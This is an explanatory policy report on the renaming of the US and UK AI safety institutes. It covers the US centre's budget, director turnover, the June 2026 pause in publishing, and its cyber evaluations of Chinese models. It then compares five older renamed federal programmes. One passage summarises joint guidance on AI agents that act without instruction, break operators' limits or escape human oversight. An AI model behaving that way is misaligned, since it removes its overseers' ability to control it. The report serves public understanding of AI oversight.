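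The choice between "safety" and "security" matters less in some languages. The Center for AI Policy notes that Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both. Its claim that English is one of the few languages that separate them goes too far, since Korean, for example, also has different words. France named its body the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle in early 2025. *Sécurité* can mean protection from accidents as well as from attacks, so an English translation could use either word.

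## Money, leadership and independence at the US institute

The UK institute kept the same chair and roughly the same budget after it was renamed. The US institute's appropriation has also stayed the same, but three of its directors left between February 2025 and July 2026, and in June 2026 the administration told it to stop publishing reports on AI models. Its senior officials began answering to the White House that autumn, according to news reports. Its two renamings, in June 2025 and autumn 2026, explain very little of these changes.

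### Ten million dollars a year

The table shows the institute's money by fiscal year, which in the United States begins on 1 October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | Name in use | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | US AI Safety Institute | $10 million from Congress |
| 2025 | US AI Safety Institute, then CAISI | About $10 million, under a law that mostly repeated the 2024 levels |
| 2026 | CAISI | Up to $10 million from Congress, plus about $5 million from a loan |

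The 2026 appropriation is a ceiling, so NIST can spend less than $10 million on the centre. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the extra $5 million is half of a two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to federal agencies' technology. The loan temporarily raised the centre's budget by half. Some members of Congress want a larger appropriation. In November 2026, a month into the next fiscal year, ABC News still put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year.

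The same Associated Press story described that sum as about one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget. Transformer put the UK institute's funding at almost six times the American centre's. The two comparisons are consistent because Transformer included the loan in the American figure. Eight times $10 million and almost six times $15 million both give a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

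The American centre's list of tasks grew in 2025 without a matching rise in its appropriation.

The US institute also has a small staff, less than a third the size of the UK institute's, according to Transformer. ABC News reported departures without giving a number. Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, is one senior scientist who stayed. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, made him the institute's head of AI safety in 2024. He still had that title in July 2026, a year after the word "safety" was removed from the institute's name.

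### Three directors in eighteen months

Elizabeth Kelly was the institute's first director. *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), a letter from the trade association SIIA about draft guidance on the misuse of AI models, gives her title as executive director in September 2024. She left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office and four months before Lutnick renamed the institute.

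In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director. The White House removed him four days later. The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* attributed the removal to his ties to Anthropic, and Transformer partly blamed the administration's antipathy towards the company. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* recounts that Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", and that the administration had responded by designating the company a supply chain risk.

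Burns's removal is strong evidence that the White House could overrule the Commerce Department on who ran the centre, six months before the plan to move its officials became public. His past work for Anthropic, whose models the centre tests, may well have given him a conflict of interest. But his employment history was known when he got the job, and he could have recused himself from tests of Anthropic's models.

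Chris Fall took over the same month. He had directed the Department of Energy's Office of Science and worked at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that he was resigning. An official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026).

Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, did not accept that explanation. In an August letter to Lutnick about the centre's lack of a permanent leader, he wrote that Fall had resigned, but also cited public reporting that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Fall and Burns. The evidence that Burns was ousted is much stronger than the evidence that Fall was.

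Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director three weeks after being sworn in as director of NIST, and he now does both jobs. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks of Fall's resignation but had not done so by 8 November.

### From American models to Chinese ones

Before it was renamed, the institute published tests of American models. It worked with its British counterpart on a pre-deployment test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the EA Crux Project dates to November 2024, and on a similar test of OpenAI's o1 the next month. All the evaluations of particular models that NIST has listed since June 2025 are of Chinese models.

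The centre evaluated several DeepSeek models in September 2025 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes Kimi as the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but behind the leading American ones. In May 2026 the centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which trailed the American frontier by about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

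Lutnick's task list and the Action Plan both called for assessments of foreign systems, which explains why the centre published evaluations of Chinese models. The centre also continued to test American models, but neither document explains why it did not publish those results. Companies may prefer to keep such results private, but Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted publication in 2024.

The centre also continued its work on evaluation methods. With *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until March 2026 on how to make automated tests of language models valid and reproducible. In a later document, NIST argued that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to analyse their results. The centre also supports the evaluation of AI systems during procurement under an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and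 services for the government.

The influence of the centre's tests is less certain. Transformer noted that the documentation published by OpenAI for GPT-5.6 and by Anthropic for Mythos and Fable lists several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found, but none from the American centre. The centre may have reported problems privately or in a classified setting, so this does not prove it found nothing.

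The centre played only a small part in the government's dispute with Anthropic in June 2026, even though it sat inside the department that imposed export controls on the company. The controls, imposed by Lutnick, led to the withdrawal of Fable and Mythos. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Lutnick then discussed access to advanced models with other governments at the G7 summit, while Fall held technical meetings in Washington. Transformer reported that the centre had apparently tested the model days before it went offline, but that the results seemed to have little effect on the decision.

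### The pause in public reports

On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, they did so because the administration was carrying out Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed a week earlier, and because officials were increasingly worried that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre was to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

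The order gave officials a legal reason for caution, because it called for a classified process to measure models' cyber abilities. It also let the director of the NSA decide when to share those assessments with developers and researchers. But it did not mention the centre's own reports. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order directed a new group to do work the centre was already doing, so rivalry between offices may have contributed to the pause.

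Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected within weeks. In a letter of 26 June, Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the DeepSeek reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese systems. Budd's letter predates the August questions that ABC News reports as the first from Congress.

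The centre published its next evaluation on 17 July, just over five weeks after the Journal's story. The table lists what the centre published before and after the pause.

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chinese model |
| 17 July | Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Chinese model |
| 23 July | Joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with the UK institute | Chinese model |
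| After 14 August | Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Chinese model |
| October | Practices for handling incidents, with two security agencies | Guidance for developers |
| 24 November | Draft guide to measuring uplift | Guidance for evaluators |

The centre had released three assessments of Chinese models and a set of guidelines since the summer, so ABC News was too broad in writing on 8 November that it "has stopped publishing its research". No report devoted to an American model has appeared, but none had appeared in the year before the pause either. The administration has not explained publicly why the Chinese assessments could go ahead.

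Fear of helping attackers does not explain the exception well, because the centre published detailed findings about cyber abilities. NIST's 21-page *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that the model's cyber abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits for software flaws.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only offensive cyber skills. The testers gave each model 41 tasks based on recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choosing, the most serious outcome, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20 tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and the leading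 American models averaged 28.5.

The Kimi K3 assessment therefore gave a good deal of information about American models as a group without naming them. The GLM-5.2 assessment named its American comparison models, but the two in its main findings were already several months old. An informal rule against publishing results for the newest American models by name could explain this pattern, but no official has announced one.

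The testers also ran the closed American models with system-level safeguards switched off, so at least one of the two institutes still had special access from American developers in July.

The centre's latest assessments of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. The Action Plan had told the centre to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points and to publish its findings "as appropriate", wording that lets officials withhold the findings without contradicting the plan. Khanna complained about the omission and asked Lutnick whether the centre would test for propaganda and censorship in future.

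The October guidance is closer to traditional AI safety than the centre's name or task list would suggest. It deals with loss of control, which is not among the six tasks on the centre's web page. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, CISA, advises companies on what to do when an AI agent takes significant actions without instruction and breaks its operator's limits or escapes human oversight. Its ten voluntary practices include monitoring agents, shutting down unwanted activity, strengthening containment before a restart, and notifying the government.

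Secrecy extends beyond the centre. In November the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads, declined to give the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project key documents about the government's voluntary testing framework. The nonprofit had sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

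### Closer to the White House

The White House became involved in running the centre well before it took its third name. Around April 2026, Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to manage the centre jointly with him, according to an official cited by The Information, whose report Reuters relayed. In June, Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios, with a copy to Lutnick, asking for the centre to resume publishing.

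On 12 October, Reuters reported a plan to move three senior officials, whose names were not disclosed, from the centre to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions.

ABC News reported in November, citing two former government officials, that staff at the centre had recently been asked to report to a White House office under an informal arrangement. This could be a looser form of the October plan or a step towards it. An informal arrangement needs no order or new organisation chart, so outsiders have little to check.

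Trump also created a new body with a similar name, the "Super Intelligence Force". He announced it on 4 October, days after meeting the heads of the largest American AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Its job is to coordinate federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry and public groups, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. In the same month he made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his "AI czar", with a similar coordinating job across the government.

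It is unclear how the Force, which makes policy, is connected to the centre, which tests models. When ABC News asked about the centre, the White House did not answer its specific questions. It replied that Trump had formally established the Force and commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science and technology advisers.

### Loss of independence or a better hearing?

Critics told ABC News that the White House might politicise decisions on issues such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. The October plan adds to the worry because three of the centre's senior officials would report to Cairncross, who helped to order the June pause that stopped them from publishing.

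The centre was never independent in law. The secretary of commerce could already rewrite its tasks, although ABC News calls it an "independent division" of the Commerce Department. The department's main purpose is to promote economic growth, which could conflict with a finding that a profitable American model is dangerous. Transformer reported that some members of the House science committee have discussed moving the centre to another department for that reason.

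Others see the move as a chance for the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. The centre's weak position in the summer of 2026 supports this view. It had little effect on the Anthropic decision, and the White House left it off the list of agencies in "Gold Eagle", a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and access to certain advanced models, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*. Officials who work beside the president's advisers may find it easier to show them test results before a decision.

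Britain offers some support for this view. The UK institute's leaders have close ties to the prime minister, and Transformer judged that it had more influence across government than its American counterpart. But the UK institute also has several times as much money, and because it regularly publishes its findings about American models, its closeness to power is less of a threat to its independence.

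The case that the centre has lost independence is stronger so far, because the White House removed a director and officials halted publication, while the hoped-for benefits are still mostly predictions. Congress sets the appropriation, so the White House could ask for more money but could not grant it, and the allocation had not risen by November. The October guidance, which the centre wrote with the NSA and CISA, is a modest sign that the centre is working more closely with the security agencies that gained power in June.

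### What the new names account for

The timing rules out the name changes as the cause of some of these events. Kelly left before the institute lost the word "safety" from its name. The pause in public reports came a year after that renaming, and the centre had published evaluations and draft guidance as CAISI for much of that year. It resumed publication under the same name. Burns, Fall, the June pause and Lutnick's invitation to Kratsios and Cairncross all came before the centre became CAISSI.

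The plan to move the three officials became public within about two weeks after the latest renaming, but the two changes were made for different reasons. The centre took its new name after Trump told all federal agencies to stop using "artificial intelligence", while the White House attributed the officials' move to its difficulties with the Commerce Department.

The UK institute dropped "safety" from its name four months before the American one did, and it still published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. This is only a rough test of whether dropping the word leads to secrecy, because the two governments differ in many other ways. It does show that an institute can make the change and keep reporting on American models.

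The shift towards testing Chinese models is more closely linked to the June 2025 renaming, but it followed from the tasks Lutnick announced with the new name. The institute could have tested DeepSeek for security flaws under its old name.

The latest renaming may have changed how NIST numbers the centre's documents. The draft on uplift is SP 2400-801, whereas earlier guidance had numbers such as NIST AI 800-2. The order on terminology could also explain the change.

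The centre's name could also affect who applies to work there, which would matter a great deal to a body this small. Christiano stayed and Burns joined, which suggests that dropping "safety" from the name did not put off every specialist. Two people are too few to show whether it put off others, and a researcher considering the job in late 2026 would probably worry more about what happened to Burns than about the name.

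## Federal technology programmes that were renamed

The UK and US institutes dropped "safety" from their names less than two years ago, too recently to show how a renamed body fares over a decade, so this section describes five older American technology programmes. Three are agencies that still exist. Congress stopped funding the other two, one of them four months after its managers renamed it.

### ARPA gains, loses and regains "Defense"

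The Department of Defense set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) by directive in February 1958, partly in response to Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite. The agency, now called DARPA, has changed its name three times, according to its own timeline. It pays companies and universities to work on ideas that may well fail. It once supported a "mechanical elephant" for the jungles of Vietnam, and it paid for the computer network that grew into the internet.

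| Year | New name | Who changed it, and how | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) | The Department of Defense, by directive | To emphasise national security |
| 1993 | ARPA | The Clinton administration, by announcement | To expand research with commercial as well as military uses |
| 1996 | DARPA | Congress, by statute | To put defence ahead of commercial matters |

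In 1972 the department also made ARPA a separate defence agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021) says the word "Defense" was added to emphasise the agency's mission. Congress had been pressing for military relevance since 1969, when it barred the Pentagon from funding research without a direct link to a military function. In the early 1970s the agency gave up a project on earthquakes because Congress did not consider it relevant enough to defence. Its budget stayed near $200 million a year from the late 1960s to the mid-1970s, so the new name brought no obvious increase in funding.

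In 1993 the Clinton administration restored the name ARPA as part of a larger economic programme to make federal research do more for American industry. The White House's *Technology for America's Economic Growth* (1993) included the change and promised more "dual-use" research, on technologies with both military and civilian uses. In a letter quoted by DARPA, William Perry, then deputy secretary of defense, described the purpose as expanding the agency's mission.

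The main dual-use programme was the Technology Reinvestment Project, which shared the cost of research with teams of defence and commercial companies. One grant funded a turbo alternator for hybrid engines, which could make tanks harder to detect with infrared sensors and city buses less polluting. According to *The Dual-Use Dilemma* in Issues in Science and Technology, Congress approved the project near the end of George H. W. Bush's presidency, but his administration resisted carrying it out. The agency therefore had authority for the new work while it was still called DARPA, and the president who took office in 1993 wanted the work done.

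Clinton gave the project a second name, "Operation Restore Jobs", which raised hopes that its managers never meant to satisfy. The managers were funding technologies that would take years to reach the market and could not quickly replace jobs lost to defence cuts. Labour and peace groups backed the project at first but largely stopped supporting it.

Congress restricted the Technology Reinvestment Project before it changed the agency's name. Before the elections of November 1994, it had blocked the project's money for fiscal 1995 until the armed services had full seats on the council that ran the competitions. The new Republican majority also required that service representatives make up most of each selection panel, and wanted a report on the military objective of every new project before any money went out. The agency closed the Technology Reinvestment Project at the end of fiscal 1996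 and started a similar programme with a clearer military purpose.

Section 908 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 104-106* (1996), the defence act of 10 February, restored the name DARPA. One of its two sentences changes the name, and the other applies the new name to references in older documents. Neither mentions the agency's tasks. The Congressional Research Service credits a defence act from later that year, but section 908 came first. DARPA attributes the change to national leaders' desire to re-emphasise defence. Because the name is now in a statute, a later president could not drop "Defense" by announcement, as Clinton had done.

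The agency's written tasks did not follow its name as closely. Its charter is a February 1995 Department of Defense directive, *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA)* (1995). The department reissued the charter under the agency's old name a month after Congress restored that name. The reissued version requires the director to consider "both military needs and commercial potential" when setting priorities, and to promote the integration of military and civilian industry. That is close to what Clinton wanted in 1993. DARPA included the same charter in *Transition 2000* (2000), its briefing book for the next administration. Elsewhere in the book, however, the agency describes its investments as focused exclusively on military capabilities, with commercial advances as an occasional by-product.

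DARPA received $2.27 billion in fiscal 1996. Adjusted for inflation, its funding fell by 23% over the next four years and then rose by 43% to a peak in fiscal 2005, while the agency's name stayed the same throughout.

### From "Star Wars" to the Missile Defense Agency

In March 1983 President Reagan announced a search for ways to make nuclear missiles useless. The next year the Pentagon chartered the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) to run the research. Critics nicknamed the effort "Star Wars" because some of the proposed weapons would operate in space. By the end of fiscal 1993 it had cost more than $30 billion, according to GAO, Congress's audit agency.

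On 13 May 1993 the defense secretary, Les Aspin, declared the "Star Wars" era over and renamed the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization (BMDO). The Roanoke Times' *Star Wars, the Sequel* described the new name as a bid to separate the programme's future from its controversial past. The Army historian Lang (2018) notes in *SMDC History* that an Army organisation had used the same name from 1974 to 1985.

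Aspin changed the priorities in the same announcement. The organisation would work first on theatre missile defence, which protects forces in the field from shorter-range missiles, and then on defending the United States. He chose this order because the Soviet Union had collapsed and a massive attack seemed much less likely. The Los Angeles Times' *'Star Wars' Era Ends as Aspin Changes Focus* reported that he still expected the country to build a space-based system eventually.

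*Aspin's "Star Wars" Deception*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that Aspin's announcement changed "very little". It pointed out that the Pentagon had already shifted its focus from a massive Soviet attack to accidental launches and attacks by weaker countries, and had already planned defences against shorter-range missiles. This is a fair objection to Aspin's account of the threat, but the earlier plan also included interceptors in orbit, which the Pentagon stopped developing before the end of 1993. The programme's budget also fell, from about $3.8 billion in fiscal 1993 to about $2.8 billion in fiscal 1994.

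The legal paperwork was completed 13 months later, in June 1994, when the deputy secretary of defense issued a directive, the Department of Defense's *Ballistic Missile Defense Organization (BMDO)* (1994), which cancelled the SDIO's 1987 charter. The directive "establishes" the BMDO, although Aspin had already given the SDIO that name the year before. This probably explains why the Missile Defense Agency's history dates the official renaming to 1994.

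The organisation kept its name the next time its task changed significantly. Aspin had ranked defending the whole country against limited attack second among its tasks, but in the National Missile Defense Act of 1999, Congress made it national policy to deploy such a defence as soon as the technology allowed.

Donald Rumsfeld, George W. Bush's defense secretary, renamed the BMDO the Missile Defense Agency in January 2002. The Pentagon presented this as a promotion to agency status that reflected the importance of missile defence, although the 1994 directive had already called the BMDO an agency of the department. Rumsfeld also made more important changes by combining separate projects into a single programme, freeing it from much of the usual process for setting a weapon's requirements, and ordering managers to make decisions as fast as possible.

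Rumsfeld did not need Congress's approval for any of this, as the Arms Control Association's *BMDO Renamed 'Missile Defense Agency'* notes. But in December 2001, members of Congress had warned the Pentagon not to adopt a structure that would limit oversight by its own testing and financial reviewers. Their concern was reasonable. Government auditors later found that the agency's exemptions made it hard to compare its costs and progress with its original plans.

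The agency's budget rose from about $4.8 billion in fiscal 2001 to about $7.8 billion in fiscal 2002. Congressional negotiators had settled the 2002 defence budget in December, before Rumsfeld announced the new name, so the renaming does not explain the increase. Bush had campaigned on missile defence and had asked for the increase months earlier.

Aspin's announcement is the closest of these cases to Secretary Lutnick's in June 2025. Each man criticised or dismissed an earlier policy and, at the same time, gave an existing body new priorities and a new name without a vote in Congress. Unlike the AI institute, the missile programme had billions of dollars in contracts and a large military constituency, so it could lose a quarter of its budget and still continue.

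### The Advanced Technology Program and its replacement

Congress created the Advanced Technology Program in 1988, in the same act that gave NIST its name, to share the cost of companies' risky research. The 1993 plan that removed "Defense" from DARPA's name also included a promise to expand the programme, but did not change its name. The programme's budget grew from about $68 million in fiscal 1993 to about $340 million in fiscal 1995.

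Many Republicans called the programme corporate welfare because some of its money went to large, profitable companies. After winning control of Congress in 1994, they tried to close it. President George W. Bush also proposed ending it in several budgets. It survived with less and less money, and by fiscal 2007 it had about $79 million.

In August 2007 Congress passed the America COMPETES Act, which repealed the Advanced Technology Program's section of the NIST statute and replaced the programme with the Technology Innovation Program. The new programme's stated purpose was to support "high-risk, high-reward research" in areas of critical national need. Its rules also addressed the complaint about funding large companies.

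| | Advanced Technology Program | Technology Innovation Program |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 1988 act | 2007 act, which repealed the earlier provision |
| Purpose | Help companies develop and commercialise new technology | Support risky research on critical national needs |
| Large companies | Could receive grants if they paid at least 60% of a project's cost | Could take part but receive no federal money |
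| Universities | Could join a research team but not lead it | Could lead a team |
| Most that one company could receive | $2 million over three years | $3 million over three years |
| Budget around the change | About $79 million in fiscal 2007 | About $65 million in fiscal 2008 |

Legally, the new programme replaced the old one, but NIST's staff would have noticed less change. They still ran competitions for cost-shared research grants and kept funding projects that NIST had approved under the old rules. Marc Stanley, who had led the old programme, also led the new one.

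Congress never fully funded the new programme. It authorised $372 million for fiscal years 2008 to 2010 but appropriated about $200 million. It then appropriated about $45 million for fiscal 2011 and nothing for fiscal 2012, and NIST closed the programme without Congress having to repeal its statute.

The name probably does not explain the closure. Republicans had won the House in 2010 promising to cut spending, and a small grant programme for companies was easy to cut under any name. The case better illustrates that establishing a programme in statute does not secure its funding.

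### Total Information Awareness

Total Information Awareness was a DARPA research programme that began after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its managers wanted to search very large collections of data for signs that foreign terrorists were planning an attack. John Poindexter, formerly Reagan's national security adviser, ran the office responsible for it. DARPA planned to spend about $54 million on the programme itself over fiscal years 2003 to 2005, and more on related projects in the same office.

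Members of Congress and the American Civil Liberties Union objected that the programme would invade Americans' privacy. In February 2003 Congress limited the programme's use of funds and required the Pentagon to submit a detailed report within 90 days for funding to continue. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress also declared that nobody should use the programme to develop technology for spying on people in the United States without consulting Congress and protecting civil liberties.

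DARPA renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness in that report, delivered on 20 May 2003. The agency explained that the old name had given some people the impression that the government meant to compile dossiers on American citizens. The programme still had no statute of its own, and its research stayed largely the same, though DARPA described privacy safeguards in more detail.

The new name dropped "total", an alarming word to use about information on the public. But critics also objected to what the software would do. Under either name, a tool that searches private records for suspicious patterns has to examine the records of many innocent people.

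The Senate voted in July to remove the programme's funding. Later that month, senators publicised another project from Poindexter's office, a market in which traders would bet on events in the Middle East, possibly including terrorist attacks. The Pentagon cancelled the market within a day or so, and Poindexter resigned in August. The scandal made the programme harder to defend, but it did not cause the Senate's vote, which came first.

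In the defence appropriations act of 30 September 2003, a little over four months after the renaming, Congress ended funding for Terrorism Information Awareness and closed most of Poindexter's office. It exempted certain foreign intelligence tools, which it described in a classified annex. It also let DARPA continue four of the office's less controversial projects, including work on translating foreign speech and text.

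Some of the core research continued too. In 2006 *National Journal* reported that two important parts had moved to a research group at the National Security Agency, where officials renamed them: the software that helped analysts work together became "Topsail", and the prototype system that tied the tools together became "Basketball". Outsiders could not tell from these names what the work was. The transfer also makes the programme's end hard to date exactly. It ended as a public programme with its own budget in September 2003, but some of its contractors and software carried on.

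### The National Protection and Programs Directorate

The Department of Homeland Security formed the National Protection and Programs Directorate in 2007. Its staff defended civilian government networks from hackers, supported emergency communications, and helped companies protect critical infrastructure such as power stations and pipelines. By 2018 it included the Federal Protective Service, which guards government buildings, and an office that managed a large database of fingerprints and other biometric records.

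The directorate's name did not indicate most of this. Department officials argued for years that the name made the directorate harder to explain to companies and to the specialists they wanted to hire. They also wanted it to have the standing of an operational agency, like the Coast Guard, rather than seem part of the department's headquarters.

Congress agreed, and on 16 November 2018 President Trump signed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act. The act renamed the directorate the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and provided that references to the directorate in earlier laws and documents would be treated as references to CISA. Christopher Krebs, who led the directorate as under secretary, became CISA's director without another Senate confirmation.

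The agency kept its main tasks but became narrower. The act moved the biometrics office to another part of the department, and the Federal Protective Service followed in 2019. Congress also specified that the act gave the department no new regulatory or enforcement powers and authorised no additional money. This was an unusually clear attempt to change an agency's name and status without expanding its authority or budget.

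CISA's important new powers came from later laws. One gave it a limited power to issue subpoenas to identify the owners of vulnerable computer systems. Another, in 2022, directed it to write rules requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks. Congress could have passed these laws under the agency's old name, though it may have found it easier to give such powers to an agency with a well-known purpose.

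The budgets before and after the change are not directly comparable. The old directorate had more than $3 billion a year, but about $1.5 billion of that was fees other agencies paid for guarding their buildings. CISA had roughly $1.7 billion in fiscal 2019, its first year, and about $2.9 billion in fiscal 2023. Several serious cyberattacks in those years, including the theft of government emails through SolarWinds software, gave Congress good reasons to spend more.

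CISA's statute did not protect its leaders or staff from the president. Trump dismissed its director, Christopher Krebs, in November 2020 after Krebs publicly rejected claims that fraud had decided that month's election. In 2025, during Trump's second term, the agency lost about a third of its workforce through dismissals, resignations and buyouts, but it kept its name and statutory duties.

### Comparing the five cases

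Three of the bodies are still operating, and two programmes have closed. Because ARPA and the missile defence organisation were renamed more than once, the table lists each renaming separately, starting with those that came with the largest changes in tasks.

| Renaming | Who decided | Did the tasks change with the name? | Did the programme survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Technology Program to Technology Innovation Program, 2007 | Congress | Yes: new purpose and new rules on who could receive money | No: no funds from fiscal 2012 |
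| SDIO to BMDO, 1993 | Secretary of defense | Yes: theatre defence came first | Yes |
| DARPA to ARPA, 1993 | Clinton administration | Yes: more dual-use research, which Congress had already approved | Yes |
| BMDO to Missile Defense Agency, 2002 | Secretary of defense | Partly: similar goal, but a single programme with more freedom | Yes |
| National Protection and Programs Directorate to CISA, 2018 | Congress | Partly: main tasks kept, two units moved out | Yes |
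| ARPA to DARPA, 1996 | Congress | Not in the charter, though Congress had already restricted dual-use work | Yes |
| ARPA to DARPA, 1972 | Department of Defense | No, but the agency gained separate status | Yes |
| Total to Terrorism Information Awareness, 2003 | DARPA | No | No: funding ended within months, though parts continued elsewhere |

Some renamed programmes survived and others closed, whether or not their tasks had changed. Congress rewrote the Advanced Technology Program's rules and DARPA left Terrorism Information Awareness largely unchanged, but both programmes lost their funding. Among those that survived, one agency took on new priorities and another mostly kept its old work.

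Size and status fit the outcomes better. The three survivors were whole agencies or directorates with large budgets and responsibility for some part of national security. The two that closed were smaller programmes within DARPA and NIST, which could carry on without them. Five cases are too few to test this explanation, but it would account for the results even if the names had no effect.

The choice of cases is a more serious weakness. All five are well known, mostly because politicians fought over them or because they grew large. Many other federal programmes must have changed their names without attracting a newspaper story or a congressional report, and they could show a different pattern. The table also has no comparison group of similar programmes that kept their names, so it cannot show whether renaming affected survival.

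The cases are also not fully independent. Terrorism Information Awareness belonged to DARPA, and when the Technology Reinvestment Project closed, the Pentagon left research aimed mainly at industrial competitiveness to the Advanced Technology Program. The survival rate also depends on whether programmes or renamings are counted. Three of the five programmes survived (60%), but six of the eight renamings in the table were followed by survival (75%), because the longest-lived agencies had the most time to change their names.

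None of the five closely matches the US institute. Terrorism Information Awareness is the nearest in size, with a budget of about $10 million in fiscal 2003, but it was building a surveillance tool that many people feared. The institute tests products with their makers' consent, and its critics have objected to it for reasons other than surveillance.

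## Does a new name win political support?

Supporters of an unpopular agency sometimes hope that a new name will protect it. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. The agency's opponents dislike a word in its name.
2. They judge the agency partly by that word, and not only by what its staff do.
3. A new name removes the word and leaves the work alone.
4. The opponents therefore lose interest in attacking the agency, and the work survives.

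Opponents of the US institute objected to the word "safety" in its name. The opponents who mattered most were in the administration that took office in January 2025, which could close the institute without asking Congress because no statute had established it.

### Was "safety" the problem?

Some politicians disliked the word "safety". At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance criticised AI safety efforts, and Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name a few days later. In March, NIST removed "AI safety" from its agreement with research partners.

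Politicians could dislike the word "safety" and still support the US AI Safety Institute. In late 2024, before Trump returned to office, the Republican representative Jay Obernolte introduced a bill to rename it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, according to MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*. Axios reported in May 2025 that both Republicans and Democrats had seen the institute as important.

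In June 2025, Secretary Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation, which are objections to conduct rather than to a name. However, the title of the U.S. Department of Commerce statement also called the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". His task list kept the security tests and dropped much of the rest. This suggests that the administration objected to the word "safety" and to part of the work, but not to the testing.

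A new name does little to overcome objections to the work itself. DARPA renamed Total Information Awareness, its data-searching programme, but Congress ended it within months.

### How much a label can change opinion

Survey researchers have good evidence that people react to labels. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, asks one randomly chosen group about spending on "welfare" and another about "assistance to the poor". In the mid-1980s, the share who thought the government spent too little was about 40 percentage points higher for "assistance to the poor". But the two phrases may bring different programmes to mind, so the gap may not be due to wording alone.

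President Obama's health law allows a cleaner comparison because it has two names. In September 2013 the broadcaster CNBC asked half of a sample of 812 people about "Obamacare" and the other half about the "Affordable Care Act". Opposition was 46% for "Obamacare" and 37% for the "Affordable Care Act". But support was also higher for "Obamacare", at 29% against 22%, because many more people had no opinion of the law under its official title, which they knew less well. A duller name may therefore reduce support for an agency as well as opposition to it.

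Labels can also affect opinion outside a survey. The Associated Press, whose stories many local outlets reprint, stopped using "illegal immigrant" in 2013. The economist Milena Djourelova found that, after the change, people whose local media relied on the agency showed significantly less support for restrictive immigration policies, according to *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026).

None of these studies involves an AI safety institute, and there appears to be no published experiment that does. An institute's fate also depends less on the public than on a small number of legislators, officials and company executives, who have staff to tell them what it does. A useful experiment would give legislative staff the same list of tasks and budget, vary only the name, and ask whether Congress should fund the institute.

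### American banks with "German" in their names

Banking provides the closest test of whether an organisation can escape an objection by changing its name. Jaremski, Mitchener and Rieder (2026), in *Banking on a Corporate Rebrand*, studied American banks with German names after the United States entered the First World War in April 1917. There were 206 such banks in 1916. More than 180 removed the word "German" within a year and a half, and by 1920 only 12 still used their German names.

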